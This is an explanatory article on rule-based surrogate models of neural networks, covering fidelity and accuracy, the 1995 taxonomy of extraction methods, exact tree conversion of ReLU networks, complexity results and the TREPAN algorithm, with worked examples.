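# Rule-based surrogate models of deep neural networks

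## What a rule-based surrogate of a neural network is

A rule-based surrogate is a set of IF-THEN rules that matches the answers of a trained neural network as closely as possible. The network sorts inputs into classes (for example, a patient's measurements into "infection" or "no infection") using thousands or millions of numbers that no one can read as reasons. The rules sort the same inputs in a form that a person can follow line by line. Much of the research on these surrogates concerns how closely they match the network and how many rules that takes.

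Extracting rules from neural networks is an older idea than deep learning. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and traced the first method to 1988. They found that work surged in the 1990s, declined, and revived in recent years. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, explained why rules should be extracted from networks rather than learned directly from the data: on many problems where people needed to understand the model, networks classified new cases better than the common rule and tree learners did. Extraction was meant to keep that advantage in a form people could understand. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, which gave the field its vocabulary, warned that trained networks might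 not reach their full potential without some capacity for explanation.

Diederich, a co-author of the survey, revisited its motives in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (2008). The user's need for an explanation came first, closely followed by the need to inspect systems used in air traffic control, power plants or surgery. Rules might also help an experienced user see where the training data were thin and the network was likely to fail, or reveal relationships in the data that nobody had noticed. Safety is still a motive, and *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) cites autonomous driving and power grids. Diederich also listed the checking of networks inside larger software systems, but cautioned that extraction algorithms do not prove that a network meets a specification, and that comparing the extracted rules with the specification gets a developer only "about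 half-way" there.

### Networks and their decision boundaries

The input to a network classifier is a list of numbers, its features. They pass through layers of simple units. Each unit in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) takes the numbers $x_1, \dots, x_m$ from the layer before, forms a weighted sum and passes it through a fixed function $\sigma$:

$$h = \sigma(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_m x_m + b)$$

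The result $h$ is the unit's hidden activation. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the bias $b$ until the network's outputs on labelled examples come close to the true classes. A common choice of $\sigma$ leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces one probability for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability.

In a hypothetical network with two features, body temperature in degrees Celsius and heart rate in beats per minute, one hidden unit has the weights 2 and 0.1 and the bias −88. For a patient with a temperature of 39.2 and a heart rate of 110, the sum is 78.4 + 11 − 88 = 1.4, and the activation is also 1.4. For a patient with a temperature of 37.0 and a heart rate of 130, the sum is 74 + 13 − 88 = −1, and the activation is zero.

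If each possible pair of temperature and heart rate is plotted as a point on a plane and coloured by the network's answer, the line where the colour changes is the network's decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the answer changes from one class to another. With three features the boundary is a surface, and with fifty it cannot be drawn. The difficulty, according to Corbett-Clark (1998) in *Explanation from Neural Networks*, is that the weights define the boundary only implicitly and are not simple to analyse. Even the single unit above has no separate threshold for fever or for a fast pulse. It switches on along the slanted line where twice the temperature plus a tenth of the heart rate equals 88, so one degree counts as much as twenty beats per minute. A real network may combine hundreds of such units, and the later layers work on the activations of the earlier ones.

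### Rules, rule sets, rule lists and trees

A rule states a sufficient condition for a class. In the notation of Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, it has the form

$$\text{IF } (x_i > v_i) \land (x_j \le v_j) \land \dots \text{ THEN } l_k$$

Each comparison of one feature with a threshold $v$ is a term. The terms joined by AND (the sign $\land$) make up the premise, and the class $l_k$ is the conclusion. Three rules for the invented patients might be:

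1. IF temperature > 39.0 THEN infection
2. IF heart rate > 100 AND temperature > 38.0 THEN infection
3. IF heart rate ≤ 120 AND temperature ≤ 39.5 THEN no infection

To work as a classifier, these rules need a way to settle conflicts and an answer for inputs that satisfy no premise. A rule set, as Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use the term, settles conflicts by majority vote and assigns a default class to those inputs. The patient with a temperature of 39.2 and a heart rate of 110 satisfies all three premises, which gives two votes for infection and one against, so the answer is "infection". The patient with a temperature of 37.0 and a heart rate of 130 satisfies none, because the temperature is too low for the first two rules and the pulse is too fast for the third. This patient gets the default class, which we take to be "no infection".

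Other conventions can change the answer even when the rules stay the same. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe rule sets for two-class problems in which every rule predicts the same class and one satisfied premise is enough to assign it. They also describe ordered rule lists, which assign the class of the first rule whose premise holds, or a default class if none does. In such a list, the feverish patient is classified as "no infection" if the third rule above comes first and as "infection" if it comes last. Each rule in a list applies only when all the premises above it have failed, so a reader cannot interpret it on its own.

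Many extraction methods get their rules from a decision tree, a chain of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a class. A tree for the same two measurements might ask first whether the temperature is above 39.0. If so, the class is "infection". If not, it asks whether the heart rate is above 100, and a slower pulse ends in "no infection". For a faster one it asks whether the temperature is above 38.0, and assigns "infection" if it is and "no infection" if it is not. Duch, in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, describes the conversion that the tree learner C4.5 performs: it joins the conditions along each path with AND and makes the class at the end the conclusion. This tree has four paths and so gives four rules:

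- IF temperature > 39.0 THEN infection
- IF temperature ≤ 39.0 AND heart rate ≤ 100 THEN no infection
- IF temperature ≤ 39.0 AND heart rate > 100 AND temperature > 38.0 THEN infection
- IF temperature ≤ 39.0 AND heart rate > 100 AND temperature ≤ 38.0 THEN no infection

Every patient follows exactly one path through a tree, so rules taken straight from the tree cover every patient and never conflict. Shortened rules, however, can overlap. For example, removing "temperature ≤ 39.0" from the three-term rule with the conclusion "infection" leaves rule 2 of the earlier set, which is easier to read but overlaps with the rule for temperatures above 39.0.

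### What makes a rule model a surrogate

Nothing in the look of these rules shows whether they describe patients or a network. The difference lies in the labels from which an algorithm learned them. Write $y_i$ for the true class of input $x_i$, and $f(x_i)$ for the network's answer. A rule learner, which is an algorithm that induces rules from labelled examples, can work from either of two tables:

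$$\{(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)\} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \{(x_1, f(x_1)), \dots, (x_n, f(x_n))\}$$

A rule learner produces a rule model of the data when it is trained on the true labels, and a surrogate of the network when it is trained on the network's predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used both as baselines. They trained C5.0, the successor of C4.5, on the true labels in one run and on the network's predictions in the other.

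Suppose the patient with the normal temperature and the racing pulse did have an infection, but the network answered "no infection". A rule model of the data should detect the infection, but a surrogate should repeat the network's error, because it is meant to show what the network does. Craven and Shavlik included this requirement in their definition of the problem, which is to take a trained network and its training data and produce a description that is comprehensible to people "yet classifies instances in the same way as the network".

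Fitting the surrogate to the network's outputs rather than to true labels also has a practical advantage. True labels are often scarce because someone has to run a laboratory test or wait for the outcome, whereas the network can label any input immediately. The method of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore needs only a trained network and a set of unlabelled inputs.

### Fidelity and accuracy

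With two targets come two scores. Let $g(x_i)$ be the rule set's answer for input $x_i$, and let the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Over $n$ test inputs,

$$\text{fidelity}(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) = f(x_i)] \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy}(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) = y_i]$$

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules agree with the network, and accuracy is the share on which they match the correct output. The network's accuracy is defined the same way, with $f$ in place of $g$. Researchers normally compute all three on inputs held back from training and extraction, because a rule set can fit the examples it was extracted from and fail on new ones.

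The rules and the network can differ in correctness only on inputs where they give different answers, so their accuracies can differ by at most one minus the fidelity. If a network is right on 90 patients in 100 and the rules agree with it on 95, the rules are right on at least 85 patients and at most 95. A surrogate can therefore be more accurate than its original, but only by disagreeing with it on some inputs. Barakat and Diederich (2005), in *Eclectic Rule-Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, report an example using support vector machines, another family of classifiers that are hard to read. On 77 heart patients, the support vector machine was correct for 74% and the extracted rules for 82.5%, while the two agreed on 88%. With so few patients, the difference in accuracy may be partly luck.

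A surrogate with high fidelity can still have low accuracy. In *CGXPLAIN*, Hemker, Shams and Jamnik (2023) found very high fidelity but rather low accuracy on a data set where the network itself performed poorly.

### Global and local rules

The surrogates described so far are global, meaning that one rule set covers every input the network might receive. Other methods, such as Anchors and LORE, produce rules that explain the network's behaviour only around a single input. For the patient with a temperature of 39.2, a local explanation might be "temperature above 39.0, therefore infection". This rule may hold well for similar patients but give no prediction, or a wrong one, for a child or someone with a pulse of 50.

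A local rule can match the network more easily because it has to follow only one short stretch of the decision boundary. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) rates rules for one input or its neighbourhood as more faithful than rules for all possible inputs. But local rules don't describe the network's overall behaviour. A hospital that wants to know whether a network ever ignores a high temperature would have to collect local explanations patient by patient, and could still miss cases that matter.

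A global rule set can serve both purposes. The full set describes the network's general behaviour, and the premises that a patient satisfies explain the rule set's decision for that patient. In the example, the rules for fever and for fever with a fast pulse outvoted the rule for moderate values. Even when the network assigns the same class, it may have based its decision on different features.

### The taxonomy of 1995

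By the mid-1990s there were enough extraction methods to need a classification. The one Andrews and colleagues proposed is still the usual one, and its best-known criterion is translucency, the degree to which a method uses the network's internal structure.

Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box. They feed it inputs, record the outputs and search for rules that connect the two. TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's tree-building algorithm, is the classic example. Because these methods need only a model's outputs, they also work on other kinds of classifiers.

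Decompositional methods, in the original sense, extract rules from each hidden and output unit separately. Each rule gives a combination of incoming signals that is enough to switch the unit on. The method then merges these rules into rules that relate input features to the output class. El Mekkaoui and colleagues point out that this procedure relies on the assumption that each unit's activation takes discrete values after training, such as "on" and "off". Searching for the combinations also requires a lot of computation, because a unit with 20 incoming connections has $2^{20}$ subsets of them, more than a million, and the number doubles with every further connection.

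Andrews and colleagues reserved the label "eclectic" for mixed methods, which use knowledge of the network's architecture or weights "to complement a symbolic learning algorithm". Barakat and Diederich used an eclectic method to produce their heart-disease rules. From inside a trained support vector machine, they took only the training examples that fix the position of its boundary. They then relabeled these examples with the machine's own predictions and gave them to C5.0.

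The term "decompositional" has since broadened, and in current papers it covers any method that uses a network's hidden layers to build its rules. DeepRED and REM-D, for example, work backwards through a deep network layer by layer, running a tree learner on the hidden activations without analysing the weights of single units. Under the 1995 definitions they could well count as eclectic, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues and Hemker and colleagues call them decompositional.

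Translucency is one of five criteria in the scheme. Another is the form of the rules, which may use simple thresholds or, for instance, be M-of-N rules, whose premise holds when at least M of N listed conditions are true. A single 5-of-10 rule can replace 252 ordinary rules, one for each choice of five conditions. Portability is whether a method works on any network or only on one with a particular architecture or training procedure, and algorithmic complexity is how the running time grows. The remaining criterion, the quality of the rules, covers accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) objects that the criteria overlap, since the quality of a rule set depends heavily on the form its rules may take. The objection is fair, because a method limited to simple thresholds may need many more rules for the same fidelity, and will then look worse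 on comprehensibility for a reason that has little to do with how it searches for rules.

Rule extraction is consistent if the rule sets extracted from a network before and after retraining classify unseen examples alike, even if the rules themselves differ. This is easily confused with what later authors call stability. Hemker and colleagues define stability more strictly, requiring repeated extraction from the same network, without retraining, to return the identical rule set.

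Comprehensibility is the least settled of the four. It is usually measured by size, meaning the number of rules and the number of terms per rule. Craven and Shavlik called comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and used the size of their trees as a proxy. Measuring size does help identify the worst failures. Diederich recalls that the expert systems of earlier decades could print every rule behind a decision without helping users understand it, and he thinks that large extracted rule sets explain little or nothing for the same reason. But he also doubts that the smallest rule set is always the best explanation, because the best explanation depends on what the user wants to find out.

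## How rules with thresholds approximate a decision boundary

The number of rules a surrogate needs depends mainly on the shape of the network's decision boundary. Rules made of thresholds can only produce edges parallel to the axes. Two or three rules may match the boundary exactly where it is also parallel to the axes, but any finite number leaves some error where it slants or curves, and reducing that error takes more rules.

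### Premises as boxes

With two features, the premise "heart rate > 100 AND heart rate ≤ 120 AND temperature > 38.0 AND temperature ≤ 39.5" selects a rectangle in the plane. With three features, a premise selects a block, and with more, it selects the higher-dimensional equivalent, usually called a box. The sides of a box are parallel to the axes because each term limits one feature regardless of the others. Features left out of the premise have no limits, so a short premise describes a large box that is open on several sides.

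If one satisfied premise is enough to assign a class, the region of that class is the union of its rules' boxes. Under majority voting, each class region is still a union of boxes, though perhaps of many more boxes than there are rules. This is because all the thresholds in the rule set together cut the input space into a grid of small boxes, and any two inputs in the same small box satisfy the same premises and get the same votes.

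*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* calls such rules propositional and distinguishes them from oblique rules, whose conditions may compare weighted sums of features, as in $x_1 \le x_2$. An oblique condition can follow a slanted boundary directly.

### The cost of a slanted boundary

Suppose a network takes two input features between 0 and 1 and outputs "class 1" whenever $x_1 + x_2 > 1$. A single unit with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 can compute this. The decision boundary is the diagonal of the unit square from the top left corner to the bottom right. Rules that compare individual features with thresholds divide the square into boxes, so they can approximate the diagonal only as a staircase.

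To build one, divide the square into $k$ columns of equal width and cut each column at the height that the boundary has in the column's middle. Column $j$ then gives the rule

$$\text{IF } x_1 > \tfrac{j-1}{k} \,\land\, x_1 \le \tfrac{j}{k} \,\land\, x_2 > 1 - \tfrac{2j-1}{2k} \text{ THEN class } 1$$

and class 0 is the default. With five columns, for example, the rule for $x_1$ between 0.2 and 0.4 requires $x_2 > 0.7$.

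In the left half of each column the boundary lies above the cut, so the rule wrongly claims a small triangle for class 1. In the right half the boundary lies below the cut, and the rule misses a triangle of the same size. Both triangles have a right angle between two sides of length $1/(2k)$. The area that all $k$ columns misclassify is

$$k \cdot 2 \cdot \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2k}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{4k}$$

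Five columns therefore misclassify 5% of the square and 25 columns misclassify 1%. Halving the error requires doubling the number of rules. Placing the cuts better helps only a little. With five rules, shifting the cuts so that the staircase and the diagonal enclose eleven equal triangles lowers the error from 5% to about 4.5%. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* notes that tree learners such as C5.0 would need infinitely many rules to represent a slanted boundary exactly.

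The five-column staircase differs from the network on 5% of the area, which means 5% of the inputs only if the inputs are spread evenly. All of its errors lie where $x_1 + x_2$ is between 0.9 and 1.1. The five rules therefore match the network on every input if none fall in that band, but they are wrong on about 26% of inputs if all of them are spread evenly within it.

The number of rules grows exponentially with the number of features. With three features, the columns stand on a square base of $k \times k$ cells, and with $m$ features there are $k^{m-1}$ columns, each with its own rule. Five slices per feature give 25 rules for three features and 1,953,125 rules for ten. Halving the error for a flat boundary that depends on all ten features requires doubling the slices along nine of them, which multiplies the number of rules by 512. A rule learner can need fewer rules than this regular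 grid because it can use large boxes far from the boundary and ignore features that do not affect it.

### A task that boxes fit exactly

A large number of features does not by itself make a rule set large. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested extraction methods on an artificial task with ten features, all uniformly random between 0 and 1. The label depends only on the first two. Round each of them to 0 or 1, and the label is 1 if exactly one of the results is 1. Logicians call this operation exclusive or, XOR for short. Two rules describe class 1 exactly, with class 0 as the default:

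- IF $x_1 > 0.5$ AND $x_2 \le 0.5$ THEN class 1
- IF $x_1 \le 0.5$ AND $x_2 > 0.5$ THEN class 1

These boxes have no limits on the other eight features. But a short rule set can be hard to find, because C5.0 picks one cut at a time, favoring cuts that separate the classes. Cutting at $x_1 = 0.5$ leaves both halves evenly mixed and helps only once a second cut on $x_2$ follows, so C5.0 learned no rules from the experiment's 1,000 examples.

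The two rules always give the true label, while the network that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained on this task was right on 96.6% of test inputs. The rules therefore agree with the network on 96.6% of those inputs, which is their fidelity. A more faithful surrogate would have to reproduce some of the network's errors. These probably lie close to the lines $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, where a trained boundary is likely to bend away from the ideal one, and following those bends would take extra boxes.

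### Conditions that count

An m-of-n condition shortens a rule set without changing its geometry. The 2-of-3 condition "at least two of: temperature > 38.0, heart rate > 100, breathing rate > 20" stands for three ordinary rules, one for each pair of terms, and describes the union of their three boxes. The saving grows quickly. The 252 rules behind a 5-of-10 condition contain 1,260 terms, and the condition itself needs only ten. In general, the written-out form has

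$$m\binom{n}{m}$$

terms. Such conditions suit networks because a unit also adds up evidence. If ten inputs are each either 0 or 1, a unit with ten weights of 1 and a bias of −4.5 has a positive sum exactly when at least five inputs are 1.

A single rule that counts how many of its terms hold can replace a staircase of ordinary rules. The five-column staircase above is equivalent to a 5-of-9 rule with the terms $x_1 > 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8$ and $x_2 > 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9$. When $x_1$ is 0.3, for instance, it passes one threshold, so $x_2$ has to pass four, which means exceeding 0.7, as before. With two features, the counting rule is no shorter than the five ordinary rules, which also need only nine terms once the redundant ones are removed. It is much shorter than the equivalent ordinary rules when there are ten features, where a single 25-of-50 rule with five thresholds for each feature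 roughly follows the boundary where the features add up to 5.

Whether that makes the surrogate simpler depends on how one measures simplicity. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) measures complexity by the length of the written-out form, which is 1,260 for a 5-of-10 rule. This seems too high for a reader who only wants to apply the rule, since checking ten items is easy. But a reader who wants to know which combinations of features lead to the class needs all 252 of them.

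### Why a ReLU network is linear in pieces

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is a common activation function that turns negative sums into zero. A ReLU unit is either on, with an activation equal to its weighted sum, or off, with an activation of zero. Once the state of every hidden unit is fixed, the network only computes weighted sums of weighted sums, which simplify to a single weighted sum of the input features plus a constant. The same formula holds for every input that switches the same units on and off. The set of these inputs is an activation region, one of several things that researchers call a linear region.

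Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a small example with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, two hidden layers of three units each, and no biases. The units in the first layer compute the sums $x$, $y$ and $-y$. Consider the inputs for which the first two units in each layer are on and the third is off:

1. In the first layer this requires $x > 0$ and $y > 0$, and the activations are $x$, $y$ and 0.
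2. The first unit of the second layer has the weights −1, 1 and −1, so its sum is $y - x$, and it is on only if $y > x$. The second unit passes on $y$.
3. The output weights are 1, −1 and 1, which gives $(y - x) - y = -x$.

This six-unit network outputs $-x$ wherever $y > x > 0$. Its units have 64 possible combinations of on and off, but only seven ever occur. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of a linear region in the literature. If each combination that occurs counts as a region, the network has seven regions, but under the other five definitions it has between three and five.

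Each ReLU unit switches where a weighted sum crosses zero, so the regions have flat sides that may slant in any direction. *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020) calls them "shards as opposed to boxes", the boxes being the regions of an ordinary decision tree. Within one region the decision boundary is also flat, because it lies where two weighted sums are equal. It can change direction only where it passes into another region. Most of its flat pieces are slanted, and a surrogate made of boxes has to approximate each slanted piece with a staircase.

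### Turning the network into an exact tree

A tree that can test weighted sums instead of single features does not need the staircases. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* converts a network into such a tree one unit at a time. The tree tests whether the first hidden unit's weighted sum is positive, then tests the second unit's, and so on through the layer. Each path fixes the states of these units, so the algorithm can rewrite the next layer's sums as weighted sums of the input features, as in the wedge above. At the end of each path, one weighted sum per output determines the class. The algorithm then discards every path whose conditions contradict each other.

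For a tiny case, take a network with two hidden units and the following activations:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) \qquad\qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1)$$

It answers "class 1" if $h_1 + h_2 > 0.5$. There are four combinations of states:

- Only the first unit is on. Then $x_1 > x_2$, and the answer is class 1 if $x_1 - x_2 > 0.5$.
- Only the second unit is on. Then $x_2 > x_1$, and the answer is class 1 if $x_2 - x_1 > 0.5$.
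- Both units are off. Then $x_1 = x_2$, and the answer is class 0.
- Both units are on. This would require $x_1 > x_2$ and $x_2 > x_1$ at once, so the path goes.

Removing the redundant conditions leaves two rules, "IF $x_1 - x_2 > 0.5$ THEN class 1" and "IF $x_2 - x_1 > 0.5$ THEN class 1", with class 0 as the default. These rules match the network on every input. The network computes XOR at the corners of the unit square, and two boxes would be enough if those four points were the only inputs. But its boundary is slanted between the corners, so boxes could only approximate it.

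*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that the constructed tree gives the same output as the network for any input if the network is fully connected and has a single output unit. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) extends the claim to every feedforward ReLU network (one in which signals run only from input to output). *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) shows how to convert networks that control a system by choosing the action with the highest output.

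### Why exactness does not make the tree readable

A tree must explicitly represent every combination that a network represents implicitly. Each unit adds another test to every path and can double the number of paths. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, designed a type of network in which $M$ neurons can represent an oblique tree with $2^M$ leaves. Twenty neurons can therefore represent a tree with more than a million leaves. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* describes finding and storing all the regions as a challenge.

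Not every network has that many regions. Since each of $n$ units is either on or off, $2^n$ is an upper limit, but a small number of features lowers it. For one hidden layer with $n_1$ units and $n_0$ features, the maximum according to *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n_0} \binom{n_1}{i}$$

Ten units with two features can produce at most 56 regions rather than 1,024. A hundred units with ten features can produce about 19 trillion.

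Measured region counts are far below these limits. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) estimates an average of 15.5 regions for networks of depth 2 with four units per layer, against an upper bound of 53. For depth 4 with 128 units per layer, it estimates an average of about 7,060, against a bound of more than $10^{15}$. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) cites a result by Hanin and Rolnick that also suggests moderate counts, since the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Even so, a tree with 7,000 leaves, each with its own weighted sum, is too large for a person to read.

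*Towards Interpretable ANNs* compared exact trees with ordinary C5.0 trees trained on the networks' predictions. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of five units each. The table shows averages over many trained networks for five of the problems, after pruning. The exact trees had 100% fidelity throughout.

| Problem | Fidelity of C5.0 | C5.0 rules | Thresholds per rule | Exact rules | Weighted sums per rule |
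|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | 99.95% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 11 |
| Points near a quarter circle | 97.5% | 38.7 | 1.9 | 13.4 | 11 |
| Skin colour | 91.9% | 48.3 | 2.6 | 28.9 | 11 |
| Balance | 84.6% | 19.0 | 2.9 | 20.4 | 10 |
| Collecting sheep (simulation) | 94.2% | 791 | 5.0 | 232 | 9 |

The quarter circle tests the staircase approximation directly, because the experimenters took all the points from a narrow band around the true boundary. C5.0 needed almost 39 rules, with about two thresholds each, whereas two or three rules were almost perfect on the occupancy data. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* attributes such differences to how easily a flat boundary separates the classes. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the diagonal of the unit square is flat and still needs a staircase. For a few rules to suffice, the boundary must also run nearly parallel to an axis, or few inputs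 must lie close to it.

In three of the five problems, the exact tree has fewer rules than the approximate one. But the rules themselves are much harder to read. In the skin problem, the network decides from the amounts of red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255, whether part of an image shows human skin. One of the C5.0 rules is

$$\text{IF } B > 92 \,\land\, G \le 157 \,\land\, R > 231 \text{ THEN skin}$$

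A reader can picture that colour. A corresponding rule from the exact tree has eleven conditions, starting with

$$-0.47B + 1.51G + 0.04R > -5.23$$

Anyone can check this inequality for a given pixel, but it is hard to tell from eleven such inequalities which colours count as skin. The conditions are the points where the hidden units switch, so the rule mostly repeats the network's arithmetic. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* proposes drawing the regions instead. With red fixed at 255, the rules become polygons on a map of green and blue. This works well for three features, but with thirty, each map would show only a thin slice of the input space.

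### What is provably hard

An exact tree always exists. *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996) addressed how much computation it takes to find one, or to find the shortest equivalent rule set. At the time, most networks still had a single hidden layer.

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* proves that even deciding whether a set of already extracted rules holds for a ReLU network on all inputs is co-NP-complete. This means that a "no" has a short proof that a computer can verify quickly, but no known algorithm finds the answer quickly in every case. The short proof lists which units are on and which conditions hold for an input that breaks a rule. A computer can then confirm that such an input exists by solving a system of linear inequalities, which is fast.

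Checking rules is hard because the proof translates a logic puzzle, 3SAT, into this task. The puzzle is to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause is satisfied, where a clause lists three alternatives and at least one must hold. For any such puzzle, the proof constructs a ReLU network whose output reaches 1 for some input between 0 and 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The rule "if all features lie between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" therefore holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast way to check rules would also solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly. The rule's premise is a single box, so restricting a surrogate to simple thresholds does not remove the difficulty. The result also covers oblique and m-of-n rules.

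Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can turn every ReLU network into an exact tree unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. (A polynomial-time algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.) With such an algorithm, one could check any rule by converting the network and testing whether a leaf with a different class overlaps the rule's premise.

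Predicting the size of the exact tree is also hard. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting the regions of a network with one hidden layer is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3SAT problem. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard to decide whether there is more than one region. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the number to within an exponential factor. In practice, exact counts have been feasible for small networks. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes counting the regions of networks with 22 hidden units on a machine with 40 processors.

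Finding the shortest set of rules equivalent to a yes-or-no function is NP-hard, even given a complete table of the function's values. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) shows that finding the smallest explanation of a single positive answer from a multilayer network with yes-or-no inputs is also NP-hard. The same is true for decision lists, so short explanations can be hard to compute even when the model is made of rules.

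All these results concern the worst case. Vidal and Ferry note that NP-hard problems may still be tractable in practice, and that the best solvers for one large class of them have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. The ten-unit networks in the table were small enough to convert exactly. For larger networks, most extraction methods fit rules to a sample of the network's outputs, without guaranteeing an exact conversion.

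## Extracting rules from inputs and outputs alone

The simplest pedagogical method trains an ordinary rule learner, such as C5.0, on the training data with the network's predictions in place of the true labels. CGX-ped, a recent method by Hemker and colleagues, relabels the data in the same way and differs only in the rule learner it uses.

Each split in a tree divides the examples between two branches, so 300 patients leave about nine per branch after five even splits, and a threshold chosen from nine patients is mostly chance. Someone building a surrogate can get more examples by making up new inputs for the network to label, which isn't possible when learning from true labels. Most pedagogical methods therefore add artificial inputs, and the results depend heavily on where these come from.

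### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, treats the network as an oracle, a source that returns the class of any input submitted to it. The algorithm builds a tree, starting with a single leaf and splitting one leaf at a time. Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), describes TREPAN at greater length and explains that the name also stands for "trees parroting networks".

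To choose the next leaf, it gives each leaf $n$ the score

$$\text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is measured on those inputs alone. The product is the share of all inputs that the tree gets wrong at that leaf. Suppose a tree for the invented patients has three leaves so far:

| Leaf | Reach | Fidelity | Score |
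|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature > 39.0 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.010 |
| Temperature > 38.0 and ≤ 39.0 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.045 |
| Temperature ≤ 38.0 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.026 |

The scores add up to 0.081, so the whole tree has a fidelity of 91.9%. TREPAN splits the middle leaf first, although it has the fewest patients, because a perfect subtree there would raise fidelity by 4.5 percentage points. The order of splits matters because TREPAN stops at a size limit set by the user. It would hardly matter if the tree could grow until every leaf was pure, as in C4.5. The fidelity of each leaf also helps readers of the finished tree, since some rules may be much more reliable than others. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026), a tool for querying surrogate trees, uses it as the confidence of each rule.

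Before TREPAN splits the middle leaf, it makes sure that it has at least 1,000 inputs there, the minimum set by Craven and Shavlik. If 45 training patients reach the leaf, TREPAN draws 955 artificial ones, all of whom must satisfy the conditions on the path from the root. It draws their temperatures from the distribution in the training data, restricted to the range from 38.0 to 39.0. It draws heart rate, age and every other feature separately, each from its own distribution. This distribution is a frequency count for yes/no and categorical features, and a smoothed version of the observed values for numerical features. The network then labels all 1,000 patients.

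The split may be an m-of-n condition. TREPAN starts with the single test that best separates the classes by C4.5's measure, then tries adding terms. Each addition either leaves $m$ unchanged or raises it by one. If the first test is "heart rate > 100", adding "breathing rate > 20" gives either a 1-of-2 or a 2-of-2 condition. A third term can turn the 2-of-2 condition into 2-of-3. The search ends when no addition improves the split. TREPAN does not let a feature appear in two such conditions on the same path, because drawing an artificial input that satisfies both could then require solving a hard logic problem.

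A node remains a leaf if almost all of its inputs very probably belong to one class. In symbols, TREPAN keeps querying the network until

$$P(p_c < 1 - \varepsilon) < \delta$$

where $p_c$ is the true share of the most common class at the node. Craven and Shavlik set both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to 0.05. For a node where every input so far has the same class, Craven gives the number of inputs needed as $z^2(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$. Here $z$ is about 1.645, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 0.05, so 52 inputs of the same class are enough.

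### TREPAN on four datasets

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with either no hidden layer or one of up to 40 units. The heart-disease data covered 303 patients, each described by 13 features. The other tasks were recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), recognising protein-coding DNA, and predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. The trees could have at most 15 internal nodes and therefore at most 16 leaves.

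| Dataset | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes, TREPAN | Internal nodes, C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

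On the heart data, TREPAN was 2.7 points less accurate than the network, while C4.5 was 13.5 points less accurate. TREPAN was also more accurate than C4.5 on the other three datasets, though the difference on the promoter data was not statistically significant. TREPAN's fidelity to the network was lowest on the promoter data. Craven attributes this to the networks giving weight to many of the 57 features, which a small tree cannot do.

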